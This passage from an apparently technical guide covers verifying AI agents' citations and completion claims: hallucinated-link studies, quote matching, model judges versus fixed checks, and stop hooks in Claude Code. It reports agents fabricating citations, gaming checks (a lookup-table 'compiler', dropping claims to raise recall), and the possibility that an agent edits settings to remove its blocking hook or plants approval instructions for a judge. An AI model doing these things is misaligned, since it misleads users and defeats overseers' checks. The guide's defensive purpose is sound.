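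Their study, released in April 2026, covered ten systems that had answered research questions in English and Chinese. Eight were ordinary models with web search. The other two were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Hallucinated links made up 3% to 13% of each system's total, and 5% to 18% failed for either reason. Five of the ten show the range:

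| System | Links | Failed | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests that the agent found them through an out-of-date search index. Four other OpenAI models had no such stale links, so all their failed links were apparently invented. These models may have written addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results, but this pattern is based on only about 110 failed links.

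Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. This difference mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight ordinary models. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

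The method can err in either direction, although the paper describes its rates as lower bounds. A real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated, which makes the rate too high. An invented address that redirects to a site's home page counts as working, which makes it too low. The researchers also left out links that returned code 403, "forbidden", because many publishers' sites block automated visitors. When they opened such links in a real browser, 99.7% worked.

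In a second experiment, three models used a tool called urlhealth, which runs these checks, to correct their own links. Failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the tool labeled "unknown", often because a site had blocked it. In a browser check of 600 unknown links, 11% were dead. If that share held for Claude, about 2% of its links would be dead but labeled "unknown".

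A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Having the harness run the check itself and reject bad links is safer. The harness can also compare each link with the pages the agent opened. Rao and colleagues suggest allowing agents to cite only those pages. If an address appears nowhere in the transcript, the agent wrote it from memory, even if the link works.

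### Matching a reference to a catalogue

Many references name a paper, book or court case without giving a link. To check one, a program splits it into fields such as title, authors, venue, year and identifier, searches a catalogue and compares the fields. For articles, the identifier is usually a DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers. According to *MuninAI* (2026), an earlier study of references in 931 papers found more errors in the DOI than in any other field. A program that finds a bad DOI should therefore search by title before reporting the whole reference as invented.

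Absence from a catalogue is also weak evidence that a reference was invented, because no catalogue is complete. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models write 17,443 references from memory and looked them up in two large catalogues, Crossref and Semantic Scholar. The lookup left 36% to 61% of the references unresolved. A manual check of 100 references indicated that many of the unresolved ones were invented, but the lookup alone couldn't show which.

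*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) accepts a reference only if its title, authors, link, venue and year all match the record, allowing for small differences such as a preprint's earlier date. This rule catches a real title with invented authors, but it doesn't distinguish a real paper cited with a badly wrong year from an invented paper.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, instead classifies a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. This distinction is more useful to a reader, who can still find a paper when only the year is wrong.

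CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, released in May, reports which field is wrong and has a separate verdict for doubtful cases:

| Verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Real | An exact match, an abbreviated journal name or a shortened author list |
| Potential | "Kate" for "Katherine", a blog post, or page numbers that no catalogue records |
| Hallucinated | A wrong title, author, venue, year or identifier, or page numbers that conflict with a record |

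CiteTracer first extracts the references from a PDF or a reference file. It then looks for each one in a store of references it has already verified, follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as the evidence shows that the reference is real. At each stage, ordinary code compares the fields, ignoring harmless differences such as capitalization and punctuation. If every field matches, the reference passes without a model judge. Otherwise, a model examines the differences and sends the case to one of three judges, each specializing in one verdict. Replacing the three with a single general judge lowered the system's F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, from 95.8 to 20.8 on "potential" references.

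CiteTracer was tested on 2,450 real references, most of them altered in known ways. It gave the correct verdict on 97.55%. It missed only two of the 1,156 references with errors but labeled 34 of the 1,023 sound ones as hallucinated. At that rate, a paper with 40 sound references would have one or two wrongly flagged on average. When CiteTracer read the references from a PDF, the share of sound references it wrongly flagged doubled to 6.8%.

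Li and colleagues also tried CiteTracer on 957 references that two conferences had identified as fabricated. It labeled 929 "hallucinated" and the other 28 "potential". The set contained no valid references, so this test can't measure how often CiteTracer would wrongly flag one.

CiteAudit provides better evidence on how often verifiers wrongly flag sound references. Its real-world set has 2,889 sound references and 467 bad ones, all with hand-checked labels. CiteAudit's own system caught 444 of the bad references and wrongly flagged 149 of the sound ones, or 5.2%. Because most references were sound, those 149 made up about a quarter of the references it flagged. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged 47% of the sound references.

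GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 valid references in CiteAudit's artificial test set, but 48% of those in the real-world set. Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, but that is hard to reconcile with such a large difference. Before letting a reference checker block an agent's work, a team should test it on references from the team's own past documents.

Requiring a citation can also encourage an agent to invent one. Naboulsi put 900 questions to open-weight models, including both raw text predictors and models further trained to act as assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models, much more than asking for a longer answer did, but had no such effect on the raw models as a group. A gate that requires a source should therefore accept "I found no source" as an honest answer, even if that leaves the completion condition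 unmet.

### Finding the quoted words

The simplest way to check a quotation is to search the source for exactly the same characters. This often fails for harmless reasons, such as a curly quotation mark or a line break. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts three kinds of match. A quotation can match exactly, differ only in capital letters, minor symbols and formatting, or leave out words in the middle and mark the gap with an ellipsis.

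In a test with 222 clinical questions, each of 14 models received sections of medical guidelines and had to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Of the quotations from Claude Opus 5, 99.5% matched the text exactly and the rest matched under looser rules. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% matched exactly, and including looser matches raised the total to only 69.0%.

Approximate matching accepts a quotation if it is similar enough to the source. A common measure is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Suppose a page contains the 59-character sentence "Invoice totals should not be rounded before tax is applied." Removing "not" and a space takes four deletions, so the two versions are about 93% similar. A gate with a 90% threshold would therefore accept a quotation that reverses the meaning. Changing "may"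 to "must" can also change what a source says, and it takes only three edits.

The looser rules can cause similar problems. A rule that allows ellipses would accept "Invoice totals should … be rounded" as a quotation of "Invoice totals should not be rounded". A program that ignores punctuation would treat 1.5 and 15 as the same number. Approximate matching is good for finding the right passage, but the program should then compare the quotation with the passage word by word and reject any difference in a negation, a number, a unit or a word such as "may" or "must".

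Requiring the quotation to match the source exactly would catch a "not" that the agent dropped inside the quotation marks. It can't catch cases where the agent's own words around the quotation change its meaning, or where the quotation leaves out the words "We no longer recommend" just before it. A search for "15%" may also find the number on the cited page but in the row for a different year, so the verifier should keep the row and column headings with the number.

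### Judging whether the passage supports the claim

A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) test this by asking readers whether they would agree with the claim if it began with "According to the cited pages". Readers must set aside their own knowledge, so a true claim fails if the cited pages don't support it.

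In the clinical study, a model judge was given only the question, the claim and its quotations. It classified the claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

In most of its failures, Opus added information that was not in the quotation. In one case, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation only recommended the aspirin, without a start date. In 40 of its 401 failures, it made a recommendation stronger, as when "should" becomes "must". Less often, it applied advice about one group of patients to a wider group, or presented an association as a cause.

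Many of these claims had support elsewhere in the text. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Opus had read for the missing evidence, and full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A verifier should still send such claims back, because the reader can't check them from the quotation, but it should ask for a better quotation before asking the agent to withdraw them.

The same selection problem arises when an agent cites a long document without quoting it. Verifiers commonly retrieve the passages most similar to the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can mislead. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" finds papers that mention both the treatment and the symptom, including papers that report no benefit. The verifier should read the text around each match and look for passages that contradict the claim. If it has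 read only part of the document and found no support, the claim remains unresolved.

Some claims need more than one source, and a verifier that judged each source alone would reject them even when they are sound. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. The two pages support the whole sentence only when taken together. In the billing case, one page might establish what version 4 of the library requires, while a file in the project shows that the company uses version 4.

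Researchers have checked several of these model judges against people. Some report the percentage of matching verdicts. Others use Cohen's κ, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment for chance agreement matters when most claims are sound. If two judges each pass 90% of claims at random, they will agree 82% of the time, so actual agreement of 91% would give a κ of only 0.5.

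*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) examined Chinese legal reports, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined models that use web search, and *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined search systems that draw on more than text. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked researchers to judge claims in long reports.

| Study | What people checked | Agreement with the model judge |
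|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 clinical claims | κ of 0.86 and 0.81 with two annotators |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | A sample of legal citations | κ of 0.82 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | 200 samples for each of five measures | κ of 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 102 claims, with one annotator | 80% to 90%, depending on the judge |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 80 claims in research reports | 69% on full support, 75% on individual citations |

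The lowest figures come from long research reports. In 85% of the disagreements there, the judge passed a claim that the researchers would not have passed. Some of the claims were unclear, and agreement on full support rose to 75% when one system's claims were excluded. Judges can also be too strict. In the multimodal study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it more readily called claims overstated.

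These tests may miss mistakes made before the judging starts. *GANDR* (2026), which checks legal answers, had two people with legal training label 148 claims that its software had already separated. They agreed closely (κ = 0.85), but they could not have noticed a claim that the software had dropped.

### Citation precision and recall

Two numbers can summarize the citations in a report. Liu and colleagues defined them in 2023 for search engines that write answers with citations:

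citation recall = fully supported claims / claims that need support

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Unsupported claims lower recall, and citations that don't help support a claim lower precision. A citation that supports only part of a claim counts toward precision if the claim's citations together support the whole claim and no single citation does.

Suppose an agent writes a report with ten claims and 11 citations:

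| Claims | Citations | Supported claims | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each, and each fully supports its claim | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Two, each covering half of the claim | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | One that fully supports it and one that is irrelevant | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | One that covers only part of the claim | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | One that doesn't support it | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%. Precision is 8/11, or about 73%. Their harmonic mean, F₁, is 2 × 0.70 × 0.73 / (0.70 + 0.73), or about 71%.

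The agent could raise recall to 100% by deleting claims 8, 9 and 10, even if the user needed them. The average also gives a minor date the same weight as the main conclusion. A gate should therefore decide on each required claim separately and use the two scores to track performance over time.

In the 2023 study, human annotators judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. The systems whose answers people found more useful had lower precision, possibly because the others often copied text from their sources, which made their answers well supported but less relevant. The comparison covers only four systems, all of which have since changed or closed.

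### Working links and unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026), a May study from PricewaterhouseCoopers, shows that checking whether a source exists and checking whether it supports a claim can give very different results. Fourteen models wrote research reports using web search. Ordinary code extracted each claim with its citations, fetched the cited pages and tested whether the links worked. Model judges then decided whether each page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts.

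For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. GPT-5.4 had one failed link in 2,159 checks, yet its cited pages supported only 47.7% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest share of supported claims, at 76.8%. DeepTRACE, an earlier audit that Rasheed and colleagues cite, found a similar range for citation accuracy, 40% to 80%.

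The remaining claims may still be true, because the judge gave a zero if the page did not mention the claim or left it uncertain, as well as if the page contradicted it. The judge also scored each source separately, so the cycling sentence would probably have failed twice. If one citation followed several uncited sentences, the software assigned it to all of them, although it may have applied only to the last. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they do not report how often it agreed with people.

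Support also fell as agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. Nearly all links still worked, so a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is well supported. Onweller and colleagues think the agents had too much information to combine accurately. The scoring could also explain part of the drop, because an agent with more sources may cite several for one claim, and each would have to support the claim alone.

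People miscite sources too. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites an earlier manual review that checked whether references supported the statements attached to them. The review estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with major errors in 11.9%. When an agent copies a claim and its citation from a published paper, the claim therefore needs the same check as one the agent wrote itself.

### Where errors enter a research pipeline

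A deep research system often consists of several agents. Searchers extract or summarize web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes. A claim can lose its citation or change its meaning at any of these steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for finding the step where this happens.

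The method compares each sentence an agent writes with the material the agent received. A model judge first looks for passages that support the sentence, and records a hallucination if they don't fully support it. If they do, the judge removes the passages that came without citations and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. If they don't, the agent relied on uncited material. Finally, the judge records an error if the agent's sentence has no citations or fewer than it needs.

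To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with the agent that wrote it. If that agent passed the information on correctly, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the passage, and so on. The researchers applied this to three open-source systems:

| System | Citation recall | Where the final report's errors began |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8% |
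| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, report writer 47.4% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% |

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, in which the information was in its material but the final sentence did not cite it properly. These errors are often fixable. TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model, and its errors were mostly fabrications, often an invented statistic attached to a real source.

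The table probably makes the orchestrators look worse than they are. The tracing works backward and stops at the first error it finds, so it misses any earlier mistake behind the same sentence. In direct samples of each AI-Q agent's work, by contrast, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%. Text copied from a single page was the most reliable material, with only 3.8% of extracts losing important context.

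The study then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the copied extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The first raised precision from 88% to 94%, and the second raised it to 91%. The gain in recall is not much larger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so it may be partly due to chance. Both changes are easy to make, and neither noticeably reduced report quality.

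The judge was less reliable here than on short clinical claims. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its choice among six labels matched the human verdict 76% of the time, with a κ of 0.62. Agreement between the human annotators had a κ of 0.71 before a third person settled their disagreements, so the task is also hard for people. Hirsch and colleagues' results are better suited to finding a weak step in a pipeline than to deciding whether to keep a particular sentence.

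### The documentation link in the billing report

Suppose the billing agent uses half-even rounding, which rounds an amount exactly halfway between two cents to the even cent. The harness opens the agent's link and gets a page with the right title, but the page describes version 5 of the library, and the company's project uses version 4. The harness then finds the page for version 4 and saves a copy with the date.

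The agent's report didn't quote the documentation, so the verifier requests a supporting quote. The agent returns "half-even rounding for currency amounts", and an exact search finds this phrase on the version 4 page. The full passage is "We recommend half-even rounding for currency amounts. Applications may choose another mode."

The passage contradicts the claim that the documentation requires half-even rounding. The verifier should return the claim to the agent with the full passage, and the agent could then write, "The version 4 documentation recommends half-even rounding for currency amounts but allows other modes." This sentence passes all three checks. However, the company's fourth completion condition remains unmet because it calls for a passage that states a requirement. The company can accept the recommendation as sufficient or look for a requirement elsewhere, such as in its tax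 rules.

Suppose instead that the page had mistakenly said "Applications must use half-even rounding". The original claim would then have passed all three checks, because they don't test whether the source itself is correct. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that clinical guidelines can be out of date even when a model quotes them perfectly. To check the source, the company could look for corrections to the page, compare it with the library's code or ask the library's maintainers. To find out whether its invoices are right, it also has to calculate some correct totals independently and compare them with the program's output.

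## Choosing between fixed checks and model judges

Cited sources and completion conditions both need some checks that code can run and some that depend on meaning. A fixed check is computed by ordinary code. It normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same files, but it tests only what its author wrote down. A model judge can assess meaning, but its verdict can change with the wording of its instructions, the order of the material or the choice of model, and sometimes between identical runs.

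### Where each kind goes wrong

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared fixed checks with a model judge on 120 recorded runs of agents operating desktop software. The fixed checks, which read the application's final state, matched the human verdict on 113 runs. The model judge, which read the action log and chose screenshots to examine, matched it on 95. Important mistakes are often tiny on the screen. For example, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, which is hard to see in a screenshot but easy for code to detect.

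Fixed checks can also reject sound work that takes an unexpected form. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the test scripts for another set of desktop tasks. Every run the scripts passed was a real success, but they also rejected 34 runs that two annotators agreed were successful. In one rejected run, the agent had added a column at position D, but the script checked only column C. Other scripts do pass bad work, as the lookup-table "compiler" showed.

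### A procedure for choosing

The company can make the choice separately for each condition:

1. If code can compute the answer from the files or the receipts, use a fixed check. "All 212 named tests ran and passed after the last edit" is such a condition.
2. If the condition sounds like a matter of judgment, look for a part that code can compute and make that part a condition of its own.
3. Put the rest to a model judge as a narrow yes-or-no question, along with the evidence it needs. Require the fixed checks to pass as well.
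4. If the judge's verdict changes when it runs again, or if a wrong approval would be expensive, ask a person.

The second step covers more than one might expect. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the authors of their checking programs had reduced every subjective-sounding requirement to something computable. Here are four of those reductions, each with an example of bad work that could still pass:

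| Requirement | What the code computes | Bad work that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is measurable | It has a numeric target, a unit and a deadline written as a date | A target for the wrong quantity |
| The prose is readable | Sentences average at most 25 words | Short sentences that make no sense |
| The runbook (operating instructions) is complete | Seven required headings are present, each with content beneath it | Instructions that don't work |
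| The privacy policy is complete | Six required phrases appear | A policy that uses a phrase only to deny it |

An earlier version of the runbook check passed a document that had all seven headings but nothing under them. A similar check on data-processing terms accepted required wording that appeared inside a denial. These checks are still worth having because they take little compute and anyone can inspect them. But the gate should report only what it measured, such as "sentences average at most 25 words", rather than claim that the prose is readable.

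In the billing case, the company might want the fix explained in a way an accountant can follow. Code can check that the explanation names the changed file and gives the invoice total before and after the fix. A model judge or an accountant would have to assess whether an accountant could follow it.

### How well judges read agent transcripts

Model judges do well on narrow questions. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether an agent had completed single steps of healthcare paperwork. Across 60 steps, it agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the labels on narrow matters such as file reads, but they struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which meant tracking every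 action through a long log.

Preparing the evidence first also helps a model judge. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether browsing agents had seen the evidence for their answers. One agent reported that the health site WebMD recognizes burnout as a medical condition, but it had reached only a page of loosely related search results. The judge agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when it worked from raw screenshots. On the same runs, the same model agreed 89% to 97% of the time when it first extracted what the screenshots showed.

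Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge for web tasks that writes its scoring criteria from the task alone, before processing the agent's run. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an unwanted item in a shopping cart. On two sets of human-labeled runs, it passed 1% and 8% of the failed runs. On the second set, it agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (κ of 0.58, against 0.53 to 0.57).

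However, the same judge refused 32% and 31% of the successful runs, so as a stop gate it would send back nearly a third of finished work. Some of those refusals may have been right, since annotators who read the judge's reasoning changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. But people may also defer to a confident explanation. An older judge did not match this design even when the researchers gave it the same, stronger model. Its false passes on the first set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false refusals rose from 24% to 44%.

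Tools make some model judges more accurate, but not all. On the long computer tasks in *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful and on failed runs) was 68.6% with a direct prompt and 80.9% when it worked as an agent in Codex. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% with a direct prompt but only 70.4% as an agent. In one run, the agent being judged had posted a message to the wrong Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, while GPT-5.5 failed it. A fixed check on the channel's name would have caught the error.

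A judge can also detect a defect without affecting the gate's decision. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's judge could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate passed all 220 conversations because it checked only for crashes and a few fixed conditions, and did not use the judge's scores. A judge therefore needs a separate question for each condition it covers, and the gate has to use the answers.

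### Verdicts that change on a second run

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the changes went in both directions and mostly canceled out, so the average score moved by only about one point. Such changes are tolerable when ranking two models, but less so for a stop gate, which acts on individual verdicts.

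Outcomes were least stable in close cases, changing on 43.4% of the prompts the judge had called a tie but on only about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. Switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes but barely changed the average. These judges compared pairs of answers, so the rates may differ for a judge that passes or rejects a single run.

Small changes in the wording of an instruction can also change a judge's answer. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" After they subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself on identical instructions, rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks. The effect was about three times as large for ratings from 1 to 5 as for the next most sensitive task. This is a good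 reason to ask a judge yes-or-no questions.

Repeating the judgment and taking a majority vote reduces the random variation but requires more model calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority needed 11 votes on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 votes. Voting can't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Showing the answers in both orders, as Yorke did, addresses that preference.

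### Scores that cluster

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that ordinary judges gave the two runs being compared the same mark 27% of the time on Terminal-Bench. Their system averages the possible marks, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model puts 60% on a mark of 14 and 40% on 15, the score is 14.4. With this method, the successful run got the higher score in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1%.

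The scores can still be hard to tell apart. In the *Agent-as-a-Verifier* comparison described earlier, all 180 runs scored between 0.34 and 0.63, and 139 of them scored between 0.45 and 0.55. Across the 36 tasks, the median gap between the best and second-best run was 0.049, and in 14 tasks the gap was under 0.02. This was not the system's strongest version, because the researchers used the marks the model wrote as text rather than the probabilities behind them.

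Some of the clustering may come from the arithmetic. Kwok and colleagues turn two runs' rewards, R₁ and R₂, into a preference for the first run:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so P stays between 0.27 and 0.73, even if one run gets full marks and the other gets none. If the 180 scores are averages of such preferences, as the setup suggests, they would cluster around 0.5 even with a confident judge.

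Scores that are close together can still rank runs correctly, but a stop gate usually has only one run and must compare its score with a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.50 would fall where the scores cluster, so a tiny change in score would reverse the verdict. Comparison-based scoring also produces a winner even when every candidate has failed. A team using scores in a gate should set the cutoff based on runs with known outcomes.

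### What a second judge adds

Requiring two judges to agree looks like a cheap way to reduce false passes. Suppose they accept defective work at rates f₁ and f₂. The rate at which both accept it is

f₁ × f₂ + D

where D measures shared error, meaning how much more often they accept the same defective work than they would by chance. If each judge accepts 10% of defective work and their errors are unrelated, both accept only 1%. If D is 0.06, both accept 7%, so the second judge catches only three of every ten defects that the first one missed.

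Gao and colleagues measured this on 2,700 revisions of 30 short Python functions. The judges were two Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and DeepSeek-Coder, from another company. The researchers set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 70% of the programs. On the incorrect programs, the two Qwen judges' acceptances had a correlation of 0.641 and a D of 0.060. The 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from 0.10 to 0.94, because the study used so few functions. The correlation between the larger Qwen model and DeepSeek was 0.021. But 24.0% of the programs DeepSeek accepted were incorrect, compared with 4.1% for the larger Qwen model and 5.0% for the smaller one.

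The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a second judge would help the larger Qwen model, assuming about 30% of the programs were wrong. Alone, that model accepted about 10% of the wrong programs. Requiring the smaller Qwen model to agree would reduce this to about 7%, and requiring DeepSeek to agree would reduce it to about 6%, a difference well within the uncertainty. But DeepSeek refused about 24% of the correct programs, compared with about 5% for the smaller Qwen model. Choosing DeepSeek for its independence would therefore have caught very few extra wrong programs and refused many more correct ones. That independence also depended on the cutoff, since all three pairs of judges shared errors when each accepted 75% of the programs.

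Larger panels also help little when their judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges from seven model families had a φ of 0.391 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

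*SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, got a better result from a panel. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they outperformed each individual judge. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Neither study used agent transcripts, but both suggest that a second judge should come from another family. The team should first test whether that judge is accurate enough to be worth consulting.

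### Requiring a fixed check and a judge to agree

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if work must be approved by both a fixed check and a model judge, the combination can't pass more defective work than the fixed check alone, because everything that passes must have passed the fixed check. It can refuse more sound work, since the judge may reject work that the fixed check approves. The proof assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy. If approval from either one is enough, the combination can pass more defective work than the fixed check alone, but it can't refuse more sound work.

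Suppose a fixed check and a model judge are each run on the same 100 defective and 100 sound pieces of work. Both pass 10 of the defective pieces, but the fixed check refuses 2 of the sound ones and the judge refuses 30.

| Rule | Defective work passed | Sound work refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed check alone | 10 | 2 |
| Judge alone | 10 | 30 |
| Both must approve | 0 to 10 | 30 to 32 |
| Either may approve | 10 to 20 | 0 to 2 |

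The exact numbers depend on how far their errors overlap. If either one can approve, a judge can overrule a fixed check's correct refusal. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), a model judge gave one program a perfect 10 even though the automated checker had found a forbidden link between two services. When a fixed check is too narrow, like the script that looked only at column C, it is safer to correct the check or send disagreements to a person than to let either approve. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software allows only the rule that both must approve.

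That rule helps little where the fixed check is weak. If no code tests whether an accountant can follow the explanation, confusing explanations will pass the fixed check and the outcome depends on the judge. Likewise, approval instructions planted in the work can't change the fixed check's result, but they can make the judge approve work that fails a condition only the judge checks.

The proof also covers only one decision, but an agent keeps working after it is refused. When Gao and colleagues forced a model to keep revising its programs, with up-to-date test reports, the share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after the first revision to 67.3% after the second. If a judge wrongly refuses a sound version, the agent may replace it with a broken one that both the fixed check and the judge then pass. The harness should save each refused version that passed the fixed check so a person can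 restore it.

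## Blocking completion and handling a refusal

A verifier's verdict can keep an unfinished run open only if the harness acts on it when the agent tries to stop. Several coding tools now let users attach a check at that point.

### Stop hooks in current tools

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code runs the programs the user has registered for its "Stop" event whenever the agent finishes responding. Each program receives the agent's final message, the location of the transcript and a list of tasks still running in the background. If the program returns the decision "block" with a reason, Claude Code passes the reason to the agent, which keeps working. If it returns no decision, the agent stops.

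The event marks the end of a response, which may not be the end of the task, so a gate also runs when the agent has only paused to ask the user a question. The gate doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn. In those cases, the agent can stop without a verdict.

A program can also refuse by returning exit code 2. Most programs signal failure with exit code 1, but Claude Code treats that as a fault in the hook and lets the agent stop. If the billing company registered its test command directly as the hook, the agent could finish with failing tests, so the company needs a short script that turns a test failure into a refusal.

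Claude Code has two protections against endless refusals. It tells the program, through the "stop_hook_active" field, when the agent is already continuing because of an earlier refusal. It also lets the agent stop after eight refusals in a row, but that count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that runs one command after each refusal could go on indefinitely. A team that wants a firm limit has to count the refusals itself.

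Claude Code also has a command, "/goal", that needs no script. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types the command and a condition, and a small model checks the condition after each turn. It returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason. This model reads the conversation but can't open files or run commands. It could accept the billing agent's old test result if it overlooked the later edit, whereas a script could compare the hashes.

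A user can limit the run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Read literally, that condition is met after 20 turns even if the work is unfinished, so the user has to read the reason to know whether "met" means approval. Claude Code also stops the loop if the agent goes several turns without using a tool. It leaves the goal in place for the user's next message.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar stop hook that can send the agent a follow-up message. Cursor's *Hooks* gives a default limit of five loops per script. Cursor can also load hooks written for Claude Code, but these have no default limit, so a team that moves a gate between the two tools should set one explicitly.

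Microsoft's Agent Framework has included a harness since July 2026. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the harness can rerun an agent, up to a limit, when an evaluator or a coded condition triggers it. Microsoft marked this looping feature as experimental. The evaluator runs in the same software as the agent, so a team that wants an independent gate must itself protect the evaluator's code and evidence.

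Claude Code normally picks up changes to its settings files during a session, so an agent that can edit those files could remove the hook that blocks completion. An administrator can instead define the hook in the organization's managed settings, which project and user settings can't override.

### A gate for the billing task

A stop hook for two of the billing company's conditions, the 212 tests and the 40 files, could look like this in Python:

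```python
try:
    receipts = read_receipts()
    problems = check_tests(receipts) + check_files_read(receipts)
    if not problems:
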